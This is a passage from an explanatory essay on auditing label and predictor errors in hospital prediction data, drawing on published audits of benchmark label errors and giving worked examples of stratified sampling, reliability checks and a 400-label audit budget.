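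The test labels have to be correct in every version, because scoring against the recorded labels would reward a model for learning the coding habits. The test predictors should be recorded the way they will be in practice. If the hospital won't pay for better records of new patients, the researchers should leave the errors in the test predictors.

Of the studies discussed so far, Zink and colleagues' comes closest, because it used real records and had a second source for the predictors, though not for the labels. Testing the blood sugar of everyone in the survey at the start and again two years later would supply most of what is missing.

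## How can one tell which error is doing the damage?

A hospital can't run that whole comparison before deciding what to clean, but it can learn a lot from a few hundred patients. It should start with the test labels, because errors in them can hide a real improvement or make a change look like an improvement when it isn't.

### What wrong test labels do to a score

Suppose random errors flip a share η of the labels in a yes-or-no test set, and a model's true accuracy is A. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

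(1 − η)A + η(1 − A) = η + (1 − 2η)A

If 10% of the test labels are flipped, a perfect model would score only 90%, and models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 86% and 82%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap is smaller, and detecting it as reliably takes about 1.6 times as many test cases.

Systematic label errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a coding habit mislabels 100 of 1,000 test patients, and two models each get 855 of the other 900 right. Model A has learned the coding habit and repeats the wrong label for 60 of the 100 mislabelled patients, while Model B repeats it for 10.

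| | Accuracy on recorded labels | True accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Model B | 86.5% | 94.5% |

If the hospital trained model B on cleaned labels, it will conclude that cleaning did harm. Adding more test patients with the same kind of errors would only make the hospital more confident in that conclusion.

### What audits of benchmarks have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used confident learning to flag suspect labels, then had five paid workers check each one, or a sample of them in the two largest test sets. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten test sets. For ImageNet it was 6%.

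These are minimum figures. When experts looked at 1,000 ImageNet images that the software had not flagged, 16% had a problem, most often a second object that the label left out. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the total for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 image models ranked on ImageNet as a whole. But on the mislabelled images alone, it moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to repeat the labelling errors. Their method probably exaggerates the reversal, because they used a ResNet-50's predictions to find these images, which gives similar networks an advantage on them.

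Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. On the original labels, EffNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, scored 87.1%, and SigLIP2-g, which learned from images and text, scored 86.7%. On the new labels, EffNetV2 scored 88.2% and SigLIP2-g 89.0%. One would expect this reversal if networks trained on ImageNet had learned some of its errors. However, the new labels accept any of several objects in a picture, so some of both models' gains come from more generous scoring.

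*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Guo tested models on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify correctly. Accepting the new labels as well as the old ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points. Accepting only the new ones raised it by 1.0 point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

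Guo also found that wrong labels are more common among the cases that models get wrong. Judged by Volkov and colleagues' labels, 11% of all the ImageNet images were mislabelled, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. A team that builds a "hard" test from its models' failures may mostly be collecting labelling errors.

Tests that need expert answers can have much higher error rates. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two benchmarks in which a system turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one and 62.8% of those they could check in the other. They then corrected 100 randomly chosen examples and reran 16 systems. One system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places. With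 only 100 examples, chance probably explains some of the changes in rank among systems with similar scores, but not a rise of 19 points.

Even the people who build a test can badly underestimate its errors. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10% as a conservative error rate for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

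OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised against using a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. This means that at least 16% of all the tasks were flawed, but the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark because the reviewed tasks were not a random sample.

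### Auditing a random sample of labels

A hospital that checks only suspicious labels will underestimate the error rate, as happened with the flagged ImageNet images. To estimate the rate, it needs a random sample, which it can draw after dividing patients into strata, for example by clinic, patient group and recorded outcome. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid if reviewers choose patients at random within each stratum and weight each result by the stratum's share of the population.

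The weights can matter a great deal. In an audit of 400 product labels in *SynthAVE* (2026), the error rate was 2.37% in a stratum with 88.9% of the labels and 66.8% in the rest. The weighted rate is

0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

A simple average of the two rates would have given 35%.

Reviewers should not see the recorded label, since it could sway them, and should note the direction of each error. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya used to calculate a biodiversity score that can determine payments to landowners. The score was 8.16 with the submitted species labels but 4.94 with the experts' labels. Mistaking cattle for lions can inflate such a score, while confusing two common and closely related species may hardly change it.

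With this method, reviewers focus on the strata where corrections could change the result most. Estimating the error rate of 33,403 records to within 2 percentage points typically took 603 reviews, compared with 814 with random selection. The method's margin of error also stays valid if reviewers stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, whereas an ordinary margin of error requires them to fix the number of reviews in advance.

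While a reviewer has a patient's chart open, she can also check a few important predictors. If patients with diabetes whose stroke was missed lack a diabetes code more often than other patients with diabetes do, the two errors probably have a common source.

### Measuring predictors again

The hospital can estimate a predictor's reliability by measuring it twice in about 100 patients. If the two errors are independent and equally large on average, the correlation between the readings equals the reliability. A correlation of 0.69 among 100 patients is compatible with a reliability of roughly 0.57 to 0.78. Two readings from the same faulty blood pressure cuff share its error, which makes the predictor look more reliable than it is, so it is better to take the second reading with a different instrument. For a diabetes code, the second measurement can be a blood test.

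An unreliable predictor may do little harm if others make up for it. The hospital can check this easily by adding more random error to the predictor in both the training and test data, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse it predicts. In the earlier example, where Y = X and the true values and errors each have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 0.5. Doubling the error variance raises it by 0.17, whereas perfect measurement would lower it by 0.5. If added error makes the predictions noticeably worse, this therefore suggests that removing the existing error would improve them by even more.

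If the added error makes no difference, either other predictors are compensating or the recorded values are already so inaccurate that the model doesn't use them. One can use the repeated measurements to tell which.

### Comparing training with use

A predictor that was reliable in the training data can still cause wrong predictions if staff now measure it differently. The hospital should compare old and new records clinic by clinic, looking at how often each code appears, how many values are missing, and the average and spread of each measurement.

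A difference could also mean that the patients have changed. If the share of patients with a diabetes code jumps from 10% to 15% in a month while routine blood-sugar results stay the same, a new form or billing rule is a more likely explanation than a real rise in diabetes. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the hospital can compare the old and new procedures on the same few dozen patients. It should also check calibration each month, since the AUROC can rise while calibration gets worse, as in the intake-form example.

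### Cleaning some of the labels and retraining

The most direct test of label cleaning is to correct some labels, retrain the model and see whether it performs better on test data with audited labels. But the gain from cleaning a few labels can be a poor guide to the gain from cleaning them all.

In the earlier example of strokes that doctors miss more often in Black patients, a model trained on the recorded labels predicts 7.2% for a Black patient whose true risk is 12% and 8% for another patient whose true risk is 10%, so it ranks them in the wrong order. If the hospital corrects a random tenth of the labels, the predictions become 7.7% and 8.2%, and the order is still wrong. The model ranks the two patients correctly only after the hospital has corrected about 29% of the labels, and further cleaning improves only the calibration for this pair. A hospital that stopped after a tenth would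 wrongly conclude that cleaning doesn't help the ranking.

It is safer to retrain at several stages, such as 10%, 20% and 40%, and look at the shape of the curve. The labels for this test should be a random sample, because if the hospital starts with the most suspicious ones, the early gains will be larger than the later ones.

Another option is to correct every label in a random subset and train two models on those patients, one with the recorded labels and one with the corrected labels. The difference in their performance shows what full cleaning achieves, though only for a small training set. According to Northcutt and colleagues, it is still an open question how to divide a checking budget between training and test labels.

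### Estimating the lowest achievable error

All these checks cost money. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) proposes first estimating whether any model could reach the target accuracy with the data as they are. Its system, Snoopy, estimates the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve.

Snoopy finds the most similar training case for each test case and calculates e, the share of these pairs with different labels. With C classes, its estimate of the lowest achievable error is

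e / (1 + √(1 − Ce/(C − 1)))

Suppose the features determine the true class in a two-class problem, and random errors flip 10% of the labels. A case and its neighbour then have different labels when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens for 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs. The formula gives 0.18/1.8, or 10%, which matches the share of flipped labels. Snoopy would classify a target accuracy of 95% as unrealistic and one of 85% as realistic.

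Similarity depends on how one describes the cases, so Snoopy repeats the calculation with features from many pretrained models and keeps the lowest estimate. Correcting a label doesn't change which cases are neighbours, so the system can update its estimate almost instantly. Renggli and colleagues ran experiments in which they corrected 1% of the labels at a time until the target was realistic by Snoopy's estimate, and only then trained an expensive model. This saved the most money when labels were cheap to correct.

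The method assumes that the data represent the task, that there are enough cases for neighbours to be similar, and that at least one set of features keeps the relevant information. Otherwise the estimate can be too high, and the team may give up on a target it could have reached. The estimate can also be too low, because the formula gives a lower bound. It is of little use for a rare outcome such as stroke, because predicting "no stroke" for everyone already has a very low error rate.

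One also cannot tell from the estimate where the error comes from. Suppose that in each of three hospitals, half the patients have the outcome and one yes-or-no predictor matters.

| Hospital | Source of the 10% error | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The predictor settles the outcome, but coders flip 10% of the labels | Cleaning the labels |
| 2 | The predictor settles the outcome, but staff record it wrongly for 10% of patients | Measuring the predictor better |
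| 3 | All the records are right, but the predictor gives the wrong answer for 10% of patients | Finding new predictors |

In all three cases, the recorded predictor and the recorded outcome disagree for 10% of patients. The datasets look identical, so any method that uses only the data must give the same answer for each. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines every kind of data problem, and they leave separating these problems to future work.

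Snoopy can also miss systematic errors completely. If coders always record a brain haemorrhage as "no stroke", the wrong labels are perfectly predictable and add nothing to the estimated error.

### A budget of 400 labels

An audit can tell the three hospitals apart. Suppose a hospital can afford to check 400 labels, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If the sample is random and a share p of the labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

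1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/400)

The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points if 10% of the labels are wrong, and 2.1 points if 5% are. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. For a subgroup of 100 patients, the margin is 5.9 points if 10% of the labels are wrong.

Now return to the two equally large clinics where 10% of patients have a stroke, of which clinic A records 90% and clinic B half. The hospital knows only that A records a stroke for 9% of its patients and B for 5%. From each clinic it picks 50 patients with a recorded stroke and 150 without, and reviewers check them against charts and insurance claims. A typical result would be:

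| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded strokes that were real | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Missed strokes among the other patients | 2 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Estimated share of strokes recorded | 88% | 50% |
| Approximate 95% range | 68% to 96% | 34% to 66% |

At clinic B, 5% of patients have a recorded stroke. Among the other 95%, 8 in 150 had a stroke that was not recorded. That is 5.1% of all the clinic's patients, so about half of its strokes are missing from the records. Across both clinics, only about 3% of labels are wrong, give or take 2 percentage points, and someone who saw only that overall figure might decide to leave the labels alone.

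The next step here is to improve clinic B's labels. If the clinic misses strokes at random, the hospital could instead multiply the predicted risks for its patients, but the right factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.9. Checking another 400 of the clinic's patients without a recorded stroke would narrow the estimated share of strokes it records to roughly 40% to 60%, if the check found missed strokes at the same rate as before.

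Other findings would call for different next steps.

| Finding | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no wrong labels at either clinic | Leave the training labels alone and measure key predictors again |
| Both clinics miss a similar share of strokes, apparently at random | Use the measured error rates to correct the predicted risks; the ranking is probably sound |
| Missed strokes and missing diabetes codes occur together | Get labels from an outside source before adding more predictors |
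| Reviewers often disagree | Define the outcome more precisely, or train on the share of reviewers who see a stroke |
| The labels are right, but new records differ from the training data | Find out what changed, then recalibrate or retrain |

The hospital would learn much less from the same 400 checks about an outcome as rare as the 14 strokes per 1,000 patients in the earlier example. The 300 patients without a recorded stroke would include about one missed stroke on average. Even if reviewers found none, the true rate of missed strokes could be as high as 1%, or about 10 per 1,000 patients, which is most of the 14. For an outcome this rare, the hospital needs the weighted sampling of suspicious charts described earlier, or insurance claims for all its patients.
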